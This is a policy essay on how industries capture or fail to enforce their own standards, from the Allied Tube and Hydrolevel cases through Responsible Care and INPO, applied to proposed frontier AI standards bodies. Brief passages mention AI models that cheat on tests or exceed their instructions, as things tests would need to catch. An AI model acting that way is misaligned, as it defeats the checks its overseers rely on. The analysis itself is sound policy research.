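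Without those 230 votes, plastic conduit would have won by 390 to 164. Only 784 of the NFPA's roughly 31,500 members, or 2.5%, voted on the proposal. Allied could win cheaply because so few other members came, which is broadly what one would expect from Olson's argument.

Carlon appealed within the NFPA and lost, then asked for a temporary amendment to the code. The directors refused, partly because they still had doubts about safety. The NFPA added plastic conduit to the code in 1984, but only for buildings of up to three storeys.

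Carlon's parent company, Indian Head, sued Allied under antitrust law. The jury found that Allied had "subverted" the NFPA's process and unreasonably restrained trade, and it set damages at $3.8 million, which the law triples. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, companies may lobby together for a law that hurts their competitors without breaking antitrust law. Allied argued that the doctrine protected it because so many states copied the electrical code that influencing the code was a way of influencing legislation. The trial judge agreed, but an appeals court did not. In June 1988 the Supreme Court sided with the appeals court by seven votes to two, according to Ballotpedia's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc. (1988)*. According to LexPlug's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, a company with an economic interest has no antitrust immunity when it conspires to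 influence a private standards body and the harm to competition flows directly from that private action, even if governments widely adopt the body's standards.

Allied clearly intended to keep out a rival and acted to do so, but it is less clear that this harmed the public. The lower courts agreed that there was scientific evidence that the plastic conduit was dangerous in a fire, and the NFPA's directors shared some of that concern after the meeting. The steel companies may have been partly right, but a vote decided by a salesman's wife is not evidence of whether the conduit was safe. Allied could have made its case openly. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission told the appeals court that giving a standards body accurate safety information about a competitor's product would generally be lawful.

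### Committee posts and the agenda

A firm can also control a standard without changing its text if one of the firm's employees decides how to interpret it. The Supreme Court described such a case, involving a boiler part, in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982).

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote a boiler code that 46 states adopted. The code required every heating boiler to have a low-water fuel cutoff, a device that stops the fuel when water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. Without one, a boiler can run dry and explode. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel began selling a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, from M&M.

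John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that drafted, revised and interpreted this part of the code. He and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, to plan a response. James and Hardin drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, worded to get the answer no. Another M&M vice president sent it. ASME's staff followed their usual routine and passed it to Hardin, who was allowed to answer without consulting the subcommittee as long as he treated his reply as "unofficial". Hardin wrote the reply, and an ASME employee signed it without checking it and mailed it on ASME letterhead.

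The reply warned that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This did not follow from the code. As the appeals court pointed out, a cutoff placed high enough would stop the fuel in time despite the delay. M&M nevertheless told its salesmen to say that Hydrolevel's product failed to meet the code.

Hydrolevel heard about the letter from a former customer several months later and demanded a correction. James had become chairman of the subcommittee by the time it considered the complaint. In June 1972 ASME wrote that the code did not forbid time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the first reply and ended with a warning that James had suggested. Customers continued to resist Hydrolevel's product. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the affair in 1974, ASME investigated, did not discover that James had helped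 to write the original question, and decided that all its officials had acted properly. His part became public in March 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued a few months later. Before the trial it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

In November 1973 an M&M executive recommended keeping James on, citing his success in getting code-writing organisations to favour the company's products. The executive called this a planned strategy and credited it with helping M&M win more than 70% of the market.

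M&M settled for $725,000, and the insurance company that employed Hardin settled for $75,000. ASME went to trial and faced a judgment of more than $7 million, though the appeals court ordered a new calculation of the damages. The Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that a standards body is liable for what its officials do with the authority it appears to have given them, even when they act for their own employers. If it were liable only for conduct it had approved, he reasoned, it could avoid liability by deliberately not finding out what its officials were doing. Justice Lewis Powell objected that the ruling could ruin a non-profit organisation over one dishonest answer, when ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone.

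Powell had a point about the money, since the companies behind the scheme had paid only about a tenth as much as the original judgment against ASME. But after the affair, ASME began publishing all the written technical questions it received, along with its replies, which led it to correct a few answers. The threat of liability seems to have made ASME more careful.

A test for frontier AI would raise many such questions. A developer might ask whether it may run the test with its safeguards switched on, how many attempts the model gets, or whether a run where the model cheated counts as a failure. If an employee of one company answered these questions, they could help that company's model pass or make a rival's fail without changing the published test. ASME eventually published its interpretations. A standards body for AI could do so from the start, leaving out details that would help someone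 misuse a model.

A seat on the governing board gives a company less say over individual answers but more over what the body works on. Boards typically appoint the chief executive, approve the budget and decide the order of work. If a company's models were good at refusing to help with biological weapons but often exceeded their instructions, its representative could argue every year that biology should come first. Each decision might be reasonable, yet the test of unauthorised behaviour would never get written. This kind of control is hard to detect because there is no packed meeting or dishonest letter to find. SAFA's founders have not yet decided who will sit on its board.

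### Money, staff time and knowledge

Most influence over standards is less dramatic, and much of it comes from doing the work of writing and interpreting them. In the early 1980s ASME had an annual budget of a little over $12 million and more than 400 codes and standards, or about $30,000 for each, even before the cost of its magazine and educational programmes. Much of the work therefore fell to volunteers from industry and government, who could spend weeks on a draft only if their employers paid for the time. The boiler code ran to some 18,000 pages and drew roughly 80 to 120 questions every working day, which helps explain why ASME let a chairman answer some of them alone. A consumer group with one engineer would struggle to keep up, especially when some 420 private organisations in the United States were maintaining about 32,000 standards.

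AI testing needs scarcer people and more computing power. Demis Hassabis gave this as his reason for wanting industry to pay for most of his proposed standards body, and he is probably right that it could not otherwise hire the staff. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing AI agents well takes deep technical expertise and costly investment in institutions, which governments currently struggle to provide. If a government cannot supply people to draft the tests, developers can lend their own employees. Even sincere employees may find it most natural to start from the methods their own company uses.

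Funding can shape a test even if the funder never asks for a particular result. The staff who choose which tests to fund at an industry-funded body will know which projects its largest contributors like. A funder may also see test material in advance, as OpenAI did with some of the private FrontierMath problems, though Epoch AI found no sign that this gave OpenAI an advantage.

Developers' greatest advantage may be their knowledge of their own models. A company can run a proposed test on an unreleased model before commenting on the draft. If the model does well, the company can praise the test's scientific merits, and outsiders who haven't seen the model will have trouble telling whether the test is good or just easy to pass. A standards body may also know too little about its own officials, as ASME did when it failed to discover James's role.

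Keeping developers out would create a different problem, because a standards body needs their criticism of its tests. OpenAI found that many SWE-bench Verified problems rejected correct answers, and it used its own agents to find broken tasks in the replacement. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a fairer test, but its criticism was correct. A standards body can require developers to submit evidence, including results on unreleased models, without letting them decide the outcome, but this depends on having enough people who can understand the evidence and have no ties to developers.

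### Rules that are too lax and rules that are too strict

In both the conduit and boiler cases, a rule kept out a rival. A captured standard can also be too lax, and antitrust law is much less useful against that. Indian Head and Hydrolevel sued because they had lost sales. If the leading AI developers agreed on a test that all their models passed easily, none of them would have a reason to complain. The public would be at risk, and someone harmed by a cyberattack years later would find it hard to connect the damage to the pass mark a committee chose.

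Antitrust law is useful against rules that are too strict, but the waiver Dario Amodei has requested could weaken that protection. He wants the waiver to be narrow, and companies do need some assurance that they will not be taken to court for discussing safety tests together. A 2004 law already lets a standards body limit its liability to actual damages, instead of triple damages, if it notifies the antitrust agencies of its work, but this limit does not cover the companies that take part. A waiver that covered them too should still let a competitor sue over a packed vote or a rigged interpretation.

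David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of seeking rules that only large companies can afford. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was running a capture strategy based on "fear-mongering" and was largely responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them.

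In August 2026, Sacks extended the charge to the proposals for an industry body. The month before, he had preferred Hassabis's plan over direct government regulation. Now he argued that a "FINRA for AI", which he said both Amodei and Hassabis were behind, would not really be self-regulating, because it would report to the government and approve models before release. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article sympathetic to Sacks, quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where American drivers queue for licences. He predicted that models would have to wait for testing, that China would win as a result, and that the scheme would become "pure regulatory capture".

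These are two separate complaints. A queue would delay Anthropic's models along with everyone else's, which would hurt the industry without favouring its largest firms. Rules favour large firms when they impose a fixed cost. If testing a model cost $10 million, that would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 20% for one earning $50 million. The smaller company might give up or sell itself to the larger one. Jeremy Kahn replied to Sacks in Fortune that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is a fair answer to the claim that testing would cripple AI, but it doesn't address the harm to small firms, which can disappear even while their industry thrives.

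Size thresholds are a better answer. Amodei's plan sets one based on training compute, and Hassabis's exempts start-ups. California's 2025 law on frontier AI places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company with revenue of $50 million would avoid the extra cost under a rule like California's, and probably under the other two, since few companies of that size can afford to train a frontier model.

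Thresholds work less well for a company just above the cutoff, which may be the kind of challenger that the largest developers fear most. A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years, and the threshold would start to cover much smaller companies. This could protect large firms even if none of them had lobbied for it. A revenue threshold avoids this problem, but it could exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

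Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build its successors raises a similar question about which firms the rule would favour. It is too early to say, because no one has set the thresholds. If the regulator compared each model with the best already on the market, the wait would fall mainly on the leaders, including Anthropic. If it compared each model with the same company's previous one, the wait could hold back a challenger that was catching up quickly.

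Timothy Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that "capture" is the wrong word because big business has no need to capture rules that it created. Such rules do differ from the boiler code, which already served a public purpose when M&M bent it. The founders of a new AI body would choose its first tests, so there would be no earlier, better version to compare them with. Applying Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would then require an outside account of what a good safety test looks like.

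Others think that Amodei's plan asks too little of the large developers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control" and has proposed a bill to do so with Senator Bernie Sanders. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable. The critics on both sides could be right, since a rule can be both too lax about the most dangerous models and too expensive for a small company. Congress may soon have to settle such details. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January and that their leaders have backed calls for a bill.

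Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime. Liability has an advantage, since no committee decides who may sell a model. But courts act after the damage, and even a large AI company might be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

### Who writes the European Union's AI standards

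The European Union offers the best evidence so far about who takes part when a private body writes AI standards. The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and leaves the technical detail to "harmonised standards". A company that follows such a standard is presumed to have met the corresponding part of the law. The job of writing them went to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) of CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. Its subjects include risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. SAFA's tests for frontier models would differ from these standards, but many of the same companies have an interest in both.

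In *Bias baked in* (January 2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, sorted 143 committee members by employer. It found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. The corporate members included people from large American technology companies.

This count is better evidence of who was in the room than of who won the arguments. It groups consultancies with companies, although a consultant may work for a government or a charity. On the other hand, a count by employer would miss any academics on such committees who receive money from industry. It also gives the same weight to a member who drafts a standard and one who rarely attends. National standards bodies such as Germany's DIN cast the formal votes on European standards, with larger countries having more weight, so a company with four experts on the committee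 does not have four votes. It would have to win over national delegations, though its experts may well sit on the national committees that instruct those delegations. The EU also pays for organisations representing consumers and workers to take part, but they cannot vote.

The figures make industry influence plausible, but they don't show that it made any standard worse. Gardhouse and colleagues say only that industry involvement in writing the standards "could dilute" the constraints on AI agents. To show that companies weakened a standard, someone would have to compare successive drafts and find a requirement that became weaker after companies objected to it, without a good technical reason for the change.

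The standards are late. The European Commission asked for them in May 2023 and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. During 2025 CEN and CENELEC accepted that the work would run into 2026. That October they agreed to speed it up by using small drafting groups and letting some standards skip the final vote. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, about 20 months after the deadline.

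Companies have benefited from the delay. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026 for most systems and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. EU lawmakers have moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had argued for more time partly because the standards were not ready, so a company that wanted to put off the rules had a motive to slow the committee down.

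There are more ordinary explanations for the delay, however. The Commission allowed 23 months for standards on a new subject, although European standards often take about three years. Lawmakers did not finish the Act until the middle of 2024, so the committee spent more than half of that time working from a text that could still change. Dozens of national delegations also had to agree, which is slow even when everyone wants to finish. Many companies did want the harmonised standards finished, because without them they would have to work out for themselves how to show compliance.

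This evidence does not show that the companies on the committee caused the delay. A committee of academics and consumer groups might well have missed the same deadline. To show that industry was responsible, researchers would need the committee's drafts, comments and votes, sorted by employer, and CEN and CENELEC do not publish them.

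## Whether a body run by its members can punish them

Even a good test does little if a company can fail it and release the model anyway. To enforce a test, a standards body has to detect possible violations, decide whether a member broke the rules, impose a penalty, and keep the member from leaving to avoid it. FINRA can do all of this because it has the backing of federal law, but a voluntary body lacks some of what it needs at each step.

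### From a breach to a penalty

Finding a breach depends on access. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, explains that FINRA examines its members' operations and investigates them. A voluntary body sees only what its members choose to show it, and a company can retrain a model or remove a safeguard between submitting it for testing and selling it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 tools for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use. Fifteen rest on technology that major providers already run commercially, but Ansari finds that they are ready only if the company running the model cooperates. One of the threats in the analysis is a company that lies about which model it is serving, and a body using these tools to investigate that company would need its cooperation.

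In a body with five or six members, the obvious judges of a breach are the accused company's competitors. They gain if its launch is late, but they may also want lenient treatment when they are accused themselves. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. A voluntary body could hire outside arbitrators, but their decisions would bind only members that had agreed beforehand to accept them.

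Under Thomas's proposal, an AI body that Congress sets up by statute could fine a developer, suspend a model and, in extreme cases, bar the developer from operating. Without a statute, a body can collect a fine only if the member has signed a contract promising to pay. SAFA's founders have announced no such contract and no other power to punish.

A company can also escape a penalty by leaving the body. Brokers can't easily do this because almost all of them need FINRA membership to stay in business. Expulsion may amount to exclusion from the securities industry, according to an article from the Cato Institute. An AI developer that left a voluntary body would go on selling its models. It might also keep some of the benefits of membership, since, as Nash notes, firms can gain from a trade association's lobbying without belonging to it.

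A company that can leave the body won't accept a penalty larger than the cost of leaving. Suppose that a company could earn $200 million by releasing a model early without passing a test, and that the body has a 50% chance of catching it. The fine has to exceed $400 million to make the breach unprofitable on average. But if leaving would cost the company only $100 million in lost reputation and business, it will leave rather than pay more than that. Even if detection were certain, the fine would have to exceed $200 million, so the body would still have to make leaving more expensive.

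American banking offers a bad precedent for supervision that firms can leave. From 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied industry self-regulation after the 2010 spill. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme in 2008, after firms such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the danger of a fall in house prices. He called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and thought the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened it.

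### The code authorities of the National Recovery Administration

The United States once let hundreds of industries regulate themselves with the government's backing. The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 was meant to end the Depression partly by stopping what its supporters saw as ruinous competition. It suspended antitrust law and required companies to agree on "codes of fair competition" for their industries. The codes regulated wages and hours, and they could also fix prices and limit production (Taylor 2019, *Deconstructing the Monolith*).

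A new agency, the National Recovery Administration (NRA), approved the codes, and a code authority administered each one. Trade associations typically drafted the code and then supplied or chose most of the authority's members, so an industry's established firms policed it. The NRA could appoint its own representatives, but they normally had no vote. Workers had seats on only a small minority of the code authorities, and consumers on even fewer.

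A code authority could collect reports, hear complaints and press a violator to comply. Only the government could prosecute, and a court could impose a fine of up to $500 for each day of a violation. The NRA could also punish a firm without going to court by taking away its blue eagle, the emblem that complying firms could display. The government urged the public to shop only where they saw the eagle, so a firm that lost it could, in theory, lose its customers.

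This worked briefly. Industries were slow to write their codes, so in the meantime the government asked employers to sign a general agreement on wages and hours, which it promoted with an intense publicity campaign. But compliance was in crisis by the winter of 1933–34, according to a review of Taylor's book in *Book Reviews*, and the NRA launched a "mass compliance drive" in 1934.

*An anatomy of a cartel* (Taylor and Klein, 2008) attributes most of the crisis to changes in what firms expected, not in how the government enforced the codes. It argues that firms at first overestimated the chance of punishment, including the chance that shoppers would boycott a business without a blue eagle, and obeyed until they learned better. The paper uses data from many industries to show that output and wages moved with consumers' confidence in the eagle. These data don't directly measure what managers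 expected, but they fit the timing well.

An AI standards body that relied on a safety badge could have the same early success. Members would follow the rules as long as they believed they would lose customers without the badge. If one company lost the badge and sold as much as before, the others would see that customers cared little about it.

The codes became unenforceable in May 1935, when a unanimous Supreme Court overturned the convictions of the Schechter brothers, who ran a poultry business in Brooklyn. The government had prosecuted them under the live poultry code for, among other things, breaking the rules on wages and hours, letting customers pick individual chickens from a coop, and selling an unfit chicken. In *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, the Court held that Congress had given the president too much discretion to make law through industry codes, and that the Schechters'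 local sales were outside Congress's power over interstate commerce.

By then, compliance had been poor for more than a year, even though breaking a code was a federal offence. Legal penalties were not enough when firms expected nobody to enforce them. The codes were especially demanding for small firms, because a fixed price takes away the main advantage of a business that competes by charging less. This evidence therefore comes from rules that many firms had good reason to resent, and an AI safety test might meet less resistance if members thought it was sensible.

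### Responsible Care

Chemical companies had a better reason to cooperate. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole industry. Canadian companies started a safety programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash argues that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

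Members of the association had to adopt Responsible Care's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what kind of programmes companies had to run but not what results they had to achieve. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* cites a rule that required "ongoing reduction" of waste. A company could meet it by phasing out a solvent or using less paper in its offices.

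Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association offered help to slow members rather than expelling them, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox published their study in 2000.

King and Lenox tested whether informal pressure was enough without formal penalties. They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the federal Toxic Release Inventory, in which American factories report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the association in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Because members were large, they owned about a third of the plants.

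Adding up pounds of pollution would have been misleading, since some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by the inverse of the amount that a company must report if it spills. A pound of arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit, then measured how far each plant was above or below that. They could then compare improvement from one year to the next with an equation of this form:

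improvement = effects of size, past pollution and other traits + δ × membership + error

δ is the difference associated with membership, and it should have been positive if Responsible Care worked. In the simpler version of the model it was negative, so members improved more slowly than otherwise similar non-members. When King and Lenox used a fixed-effects model, which allows for permanent differences between firms or plants, δ was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. That model estimates δ only from companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. The study is good evidence that members did not improve faster than non-members, but weak evidence that membership slowed their improvement.

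The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the period. Its rate of improvement rose after 1990 mainly because non-members sped up, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. The association could have claimed a great success if it had looked only at its members.

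Members also tended to be dirtier than other firms in the same industry. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this as adverse selection, in which the companies most eager to join may be those with the most to hide. Moral hazard can then follow if a company makes less effort because membership has relieved the pressure on it. A weak developer might want to join an AI standards body for similar reasons, and a careful one would gain little from being associated with it.

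The study has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier. If they had already made the easy reductions, they would also have improved more slowly. King and Lenox measured emissions, but the codes also covered accidents, transport and worker safety.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of company that joined Responsible Care. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they estimated that plants in the programme had about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants outside it. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that the programme reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant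 and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract less notice. A voluntary AI body might likewise be better at preventing failures that immediately embarrass a developer than harms that nobody can trace.

The industry did change the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie of the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a mandatory security programme. The association later also required members to have their management systems certified by outsiders. It is unclear whether this reduced pollution, because the data in these studies end before certification began. An auditor can also certify that a company has a good management system without finding that the company pollutes less.

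In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance and discipline members through outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation. He also cites a federal report that credits his research with Lenox with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. That may well be true, but it would explain why the association changed the programme, not how well the new version worked.

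### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear utilities built a much stronger body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to inspect their plants. They founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses the plants and can shut them down.

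As of 2010, INPO inspected every site every 24 months with a team of about 20 people, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. The team spent two weeks studying data, two weeks at the plant and one or two more writing and reviewing its report. It avoided checklists, which might have encouraged plants to tick boxes.

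INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year, its president met the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read them every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. At dinner afterwards, before a larger audience, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

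Poor grades brought a financial penalty as well as embarrassment. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charged lower premiums to plants with better grades. It also required plant owners to be active INPO members or to show how they would arrange equivalent oversight. No owner had ever tried the alternative, and if one had left INPO, the insurer's board would soon have discussed ending that owner's cover. Membership was formally voluntary, but leaving would have been very expensive.

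INPO's power grew out of its dispute with Philadelphia Electric over the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Its inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984. A year later, INPO found that performance was still declining, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert's *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*. In a letter that January, INPO's president, Zack Pate, told Philadelphia Electric's chairman that standards were "unacceptably low". INPO had identified 431 shortfalls, including 141 in how staff did their jobs.

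The plant kept running until 31 March 1987, when the NRC ordered it to shut down, 27 months after INPO's first warnings. According to Three Mile Island Alert, operators had been sleeping, playing video games and fighting with rubber bands and paper balls. Its *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* quotes Pate calling the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The company then drew up a recovery plan for restarting the plant. INPO convened an industry panel that condemned the plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

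The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the NRC's order. If so, INPO detected and judged the problem well but needed a regulator to stop the reactors. Its criticism of the recovery plan also carried more weight because the plant was already shut and needed the NRC's permission to reopen. At other plants, INPO got results more quietly. Its president testified that during its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

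Joseph Rees titled his standard study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because one utility's accident could ruin the rest. He credited INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents, but he also described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox see the NRC's presence as a reason INPO succeeded where Responsible Care did not. INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessments, while the chemical association had no comparable regulator to turn to.

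Safety improved between the 1980s and 2010. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor to none, and workers' collective radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every utility belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare. Nobody can therefore separate INPO's effect from the industry's general progress the way King and Lenox could, at least roughly, for Responsible Care.

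INPO is also hard to judge from outside because it is secretive. Only chief executives and site managers received a plant's assessment, although INPO met the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some inspections as too lenient and asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. INPO is still running, and its president spoke at the NRC's conference this year, according to the NRC's *Special plenary session transcript* (2026).

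Its board consisted entirely of utility executives, according to World Nuclear News. An industry can therefore control a body that punishes its members, at least when those members have enough to lose.

### What frontier AI shares with nuclear power

Frontier AI has even fewer firms than nuclear power. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members. They could easily pay for something like INPO, whose 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the 104 reactors. INPO spent part of that on matching industry salaries, as Google wants FARO to do.

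The companies also share some of the loss from an accident. If one developer's model helped someone cause a disaster, Congress might restrict every developer's models. But a smaller failure can help a developer's competitors. When the commerce secretary put Anthropic's Fable 5 under export controls in June, OpenAI and Google could still sell their models to Anthropic's customers. Nuclear utilities mostly sold power in separate territories under government regulation, so they gained much less from another utility's problems.

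Competition would make INPO's methods harder to copy. Utilities could lend engineers to inspect one another's reactors without giving away much. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks examining an unreleased Google model would learn things that OpenAI wanted to know. Michael Bromwich, the federal official in charge of offshore drilling, warned of the same problem in the oil industry, where companies might resist inspections that revealed their technology to one another. An AI body could use its own inspectors, but it would lose some of the mutual teaching that made INPO useful to its members. Competitors could also learn what a company was about to release just from hearing its results read out.

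Nuclear plants also change slowly enough that INPO could visit a site every two years. An AI developer may release several models in that time, so an AI inspectorate would have to work almost continuously.

AI also lacks an insurer with the leverage over developers that Nuclear Electric Insurance has over utilities. Creating one would be difficult because the potential losses are so large and the data so scarce. Thomas points out that private insurers offer only $500 million of cover for nuclear accidents, and the government provides another layer above that. He adds that cyber insurers have struggled with data that are secret and soon out of date, and AI insurers would face the same problem.

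Above all, AI has no equivalent of the NRC. CAISI can test models but doesn't license them. An AI body could send serious findings to the Commerce Department, but the department had no published rules when it acted against Fable 5. If companies can't predict who will be penalized or why, the threat of a penalty gives them little reason to follow a particular test.

Some of the missing conditions could appear after an accident. Rees found that nuclear utilities had behaved like separate "islands" before Three Mile Island, so their cooperation resulted from the crisis. The oil spill commission used the same history to argue that oil companies could build a similar institute. Waiting for such a crisis would be a dangerous way to get an AI body that works.

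### When a joint penalty becomes an illegal boycott

The chemical companies were not entirely free to choose harsher penalties. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits the penalties that members of an industry can agree to impose. The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. These can include group boycotts, in which competitors agree to refuse to deal with a rival or to press its suppliers or customers to do the same.

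The women's clothing industry once ran nearly every step of enforcement privately. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, a group of dress designers and manufacturers, wanted to stop cheaper firms from copying its members' designs. It sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, and it ran tribunals, with a right of appeal, to decide whether a dress was a copy. Members refused to sell to retailers that stocked copies, and the Guild fined members that violated this boycott. By 1936 about 12,000 retailers had signed agreements to cooperate, and the Guild's members made more than 60% of dresses in the higher price range.

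The Supreme Court ruled against the Guild in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941). The Guild argued that copying was wrong and that it needed to protect its members. The Court answered that even illegal copying would not justify a private combination to suppress it. The Court also objected to the system that made the Guild effective, describing it as an extra-governmental agency with its own tribunals for punishing violations.

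Later courts have been more forgiving. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member without a hearing as automatically illegal. Courts would presume the expulsion illegal only in circumstances such as the cooperative having market power or controlling something that firms needed to compete. Otherwise, a court would weigh the benefits of the rule against the harm. This would protect a small AI body better than one that included most of the leading developers, although a body becomes more useful for safety as more of them join.

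Claiming to protect the public is not a sufficient defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. An agreement among AI companies to test whether models can help make pathogens is easier to defend than that ban, but an agreement to release models less often, without any test, might look much like an agreement to limit output.

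Federal supervision helps protect such a body from antitrust liability, but only if it covers the decision in dispute. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its member firms to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Texas securities dealer who was not a member. It gave him no notice or hearing and refused to tell him why. This would ordinarily have been an illegal boycott, but the exchange replied that federal securities law gave it the duty to regulate its members. The Supreme Court agreed that securities law allowed some conduct that antitrust law would otherwise forbid, but only as far as necessary to make securities regulation work. It found that cutting Silver off without a hearing was not necessary. The SEC had no power at the time to review how the exchange applied its rules in such a case, so courts had to provide a check under antitrust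 law.

Official status doesn't guarantee protection from antitrust law. *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) concerned a state agency with eight members, six of them practising dentists. Other businesses had begun whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering them and their suppliers to stop, although the law did not clearly say that only dentists could whiten teeth. State agencies can often claim immunity from federal antitrust law, but the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates has that immunity only if the state actively supervises it.

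A state that handed enforcement to a board of AI developers would face the same requirement. A federal body would need protection from Congress. Thomas argues that FINRA can coordinate rules among competing brokers without antitrust liability because Congress put the system in statute. SAFA has no such statute. The waiver Amodei has asked for could provide some of that protection if it covered joint penalties as well as joint discussions. But without some right to a hearing, it could leave a company in Silver's position with no remedy.

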